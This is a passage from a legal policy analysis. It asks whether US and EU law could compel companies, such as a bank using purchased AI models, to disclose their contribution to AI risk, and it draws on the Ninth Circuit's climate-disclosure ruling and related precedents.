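Scope 3 figures concern what a company's suppliers and customers do. The court decided the figures were too far removed from the company's own business to be commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains why the requirement failed. Companies would have to collect data from others or rely on industry averages, and the court thought neither was accurate enough to justify forcing companies to report. California could instead encourage voluntary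 reporting or produce its own estimates. The state had also offered no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

Some such evidence exists, including Cho and colleagues' study of suppliers, but most of it comes from customers that chose to report. The court's view that Scope 3 emissions are too remote to matter to investors is least convincing for oil companies, whose profits depend on customers burning what they sell. The decision also leaves California with a rule like the one that may have led British companies to shift emissions to their suppliers.

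SB 261 failed because it asked companies for predictions and value judgments. They would have had to say how future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputation might affect them, and how climate change should shape their plans. Stempel (2026) reports in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* that the three judges agreed on this point, calling the required judgments "value-laden" and the subject "politically fraught". SB 261 was based on the climate task force's framework, which investors helped design for their own use.

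### What the court left open

The ruling decides only whether California may enforce the laws while the lawsuit continues. The court did not say whether the easier Zauderer test applies to Scope 1 and 2 figures. It told the trial judge to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the Scope 3 requirement. If it can't, companies may no longer have to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions either. The Supreme Court could still take up the case.

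The Chamber called the decision an "important victory" and plans to seek a permanent ban on enforcement. Judge Mark Bennett, who partly dissented, would already have blocked both laws. Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors and companies, reaffirmed its support for the laws, which California's attorney general and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) also defended. In May, EDF (2026) had pointed out that nearly 90% of S&P 500 companies already report Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and nearly 70% report Scope 3. This suggests the work is manageable for large companies, but opponents can use the same figures to argue that voluntary reporting is enough.

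### A compulsory estimate of AI risk

Suppose a state ordered the bank in the earlier examples to publish an estimate of how much its use of AI adds to the chance of a catastrophe. The estimate would have the weaknesses of both a Scope 3 figure and an SB 261 report. It would depend mostly on what a developer did with the bank's money and what other people later did with the developer's models. The bank would also have to predict events that have never happened.

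Scope 3 estimates are rough, but estimates of the harm done by a customer's fees can differ by a factor of thousands. If industry averages for emissions are too inaccurate to justify compulsion, these estimates are very unlikely to justify it. The state could not easily argue that investors need them, because the bank would bear almost none of the harm. It would also have no studies showing that such reports make anyone safer. And a company that states its "contribution" to a catastrophe comes close to accepting blame, which the Scope 1 and 2 rules did not require.

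The court also noted that California could regulate emissions directly. A judge could likewise ask why a state worried about dangerous models doesn't regulate their developers.

A fixed warning would spare companies from calculating their contribution, but it would probably still fail in court. California's Proposition 65 requires warnings on products that contain substances linked to cancer. It came to cover the weedkiller glyphosate after an international agency called it "probably carcinogenic" in 2015. Hall Approved's *Nawg v. Rob Bonta* notes that no scientific consensus supported that view, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the warning. Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

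Sokhansanj and Arnold describe two other cases that bear on AI. The Ninth Circuit blocked a law requiring online services to report the risks their products pose to children, because the services would have had to "opine" on what is harmful. The court also blocked a law requiring social media companies to report how they handle topics such as hate speech and misinformation, but suggested that a state could make them publish the policies they already have.

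### A rule that asks only for facts

A state could instead ask the bank which models run its critical services, what they do, and which actions they can take without a person's approval. It could also ask how long the bank would need to replace each model and how much it pays each developer. The bank would not have to say whether any of this was dangerous. The table compares several possible requirements with the nearest Ninth Circuit precedents.

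| What the bank would have to publish | Closest precedent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Models used, their tasks and their permissions | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Probably lawful |
| The bank's existing rules for checking its AI | Social media companies' existing policies | Probably lawful |
| Ways its AI might harm the public | Online services' reports on risks to children | Probably unlawful |
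| A fixed warning about catastrophic AI risk | Glyphosate warning | Probably unlawful |
| An estimate of its own contribution | Scope 3 emissions and SB 261 reports | Very probably unlawful |

California already has an AI law that requires mainly factual disclosures. AB 2013 makes developers publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. The developer xAI sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law. The judge held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the Zauderer test, which is easier for the state to meet, and warned that xAI might still win.

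xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight First Amendment Institute argues for a more relaxed test for laws that give the public accurate information about products. There is some precedent for upholding factual reports. Judge Koh (2025), in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*, upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report information about their prices. Facts are not automatically safe, though. Law360's *Judge Finds NM PFAS Label Likely Violates First Amendment* reports that a federal judge in New Mexico temporarily blocked labels on products intentionally made with PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals.

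Publishing a full list of permissions could help attackers, so the bank might give the sensitive details only to its supervisor. The supervisor could then work out how much the banks depend on the same model, which no bank can do alone. The Ninth Circuit suggested that the state could estimate emissions instead of requiring Scope 3 reports. A state agency could likewise add up payments to developers, but it would have no better way than the bank to estimate the risk they create.

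### The federal test

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a climate rule in March 2024 by three votes to two. The rule, which never took effect, would have required only larger listed companies to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and only when those emissions were material. The SEC paused it a month later because of lawsuits, stopped defending it in March 2025 and proposed to withdraw it in June 2026.

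The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) argues that Congress never gave the agency the power to issue such rules. It also argues that compulsory disclosure should follow the Supreme Court's materiality test, which asks what a reasonable investor would consider important when buying or selling shares. It rejects disclosure that "some political interests" want in order to influence how companies behave. That rules out the main purpose of reporting a contribution to AI risk, which is to make companies weigh harm to people other than their shareholders.

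If the SEC rescinds its climate disclosure rules, companies would still have to disclose some climate matters under older rules. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) explains that material ones may belong among a company's risk factors or in its discussion of its business and lawsuits. The older rules apply to AI too. A bank that would lose a large part of its profits if one model failed for a week may have to tell investors about that risk, but it doesn't have to mention that the failure would also hurt customers of other banks.

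In December 2025, an advisory committee that represents investors recommended that the SEC ask companies to define what they mean by AI, describe how the board oversees it, and report any material effects on their operations and customers. The committee did not propose that companies report how their purchases affect catastrophic risk.

### What EU law asks of deployers and developers

The EU AI Act gives deployers duties mainly when they use "high-risk" systems, which it defines by purpose. These include AI that assesses whether a person qualifies for credit, so the bank's loan model would probably count. The bank must follow the supplier's instructions, have trained people oversee the system, keep records, and suspend the system if it appears dangerous. It must also tell loan applicants that it uses the system.

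Before first using such a model, the bank must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights and send the results to a regulator. This compulsory report covers harm to outsiders, but only to those whom the bank's own use is likely to affect, such as an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects. It does not cover the victims of a later model that the bank's fees helped pay for.

An EU amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys.

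Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk in the Act's narrow sense, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A bank that only buys access to such a model has none of these duties.

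### Could double materiality already cover AI risk?

In principle, the EU's sustainability reporting rules could require a company that uses AI to report its contribution to AI risk. The rules have no dedicated AI topic, but companies must report material impacts that the standard topics don't cover, including those connected with their suppliers. A company judges a possible harm by its severity and likelihood. For harms to human rights, severity takes precedence, so a company can't dismiss a harm that could kill a million people just because it is unlikely.

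The bank would still have to decide whether the harm is connected closely enough to its business. It could reasonably call its fees immaterial, and an auditor would struggle to prove otherwise. A payment company that handles a third of a country's card payments would find it harder to call its dependence on a single model immaterial. Double materiality is therefore more likely to reveal shared dependence than the effects of funding developers.

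Financial supervisors already collect some information about shared dependence under a different EU law. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial companies to keep a register of their technology suppliers that records which functions depend on each supplier and how easily the company could replace it. Supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system. A contract for an AI model can fall under these rules, but the registers were not designed to record what an AI agent may do without approval.

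### Whom the frontier AI laws cover

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and tell the state about their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law sets a low threshold for catastrophe of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements.

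A bank that runs 50,000 agents on a purchased model has no reporting duty under SB 53. The bank can use the developer's published framework when it chooses a supplier, but the law gives neither the state nor the developer information about how much the bank depends on the model.

### Small companies and standard wording

The cost of a report doesn't shrink in proportion to the size of the company. If lawyers and consultants charge $100,000 to prepare a statement on AI risk, the bill is 0.001% of revenue for a bank that takes in $10 billion, and 2% for a software company that takes in $5 million. A revenue threshold would exempt the software company, but the bank might still send it a long questionnaire. *U.S. Chamber Welcomes Decision to Pause California Climate Disclosure Law* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025) makes this complaint about California's climate laws, which it says impose "massive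 compliance costs for companies and their supply chains".

A company that uses three AI tools would spend much less on a factual form, and a standard version would let the company send every customer the same answers. Revenue is a poor guide to systemic risk. A small company that processes payments for a hundred banks may pose more systemic risk than a large retailer that uses AI to write product descriptions, so a threshold based on critical services would reflect that risk better than one based on revenue.

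Lawyers have good reason to keep statements about AI risk vague, because a specific claim that turns out to be wrong could lead to a lawsuit, while a general warning is nearly always true. If a law required every company to discuss its contribution to AI risk, a lawyer could write one sentence for all of them: "We use AI systems supplied by others, and the development of AI may pose risks to society." That would satisfy a loosely written rule, but readers would learn nothing about the company. Few UK annual reports have much substance on AI risk, even though companies can choose what to discuss.

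A specific question such as "Which model approves payments, and up to what amount?" is harder to answer with standard wording. A company could still shorten its answers by deciding that few of its services are "critical", so the law would need to define that word, perhaps by the number of customers who would lose a service if the model stopped working. An inspector could compare a bank's answers with its contracts and the settings on its payment system.
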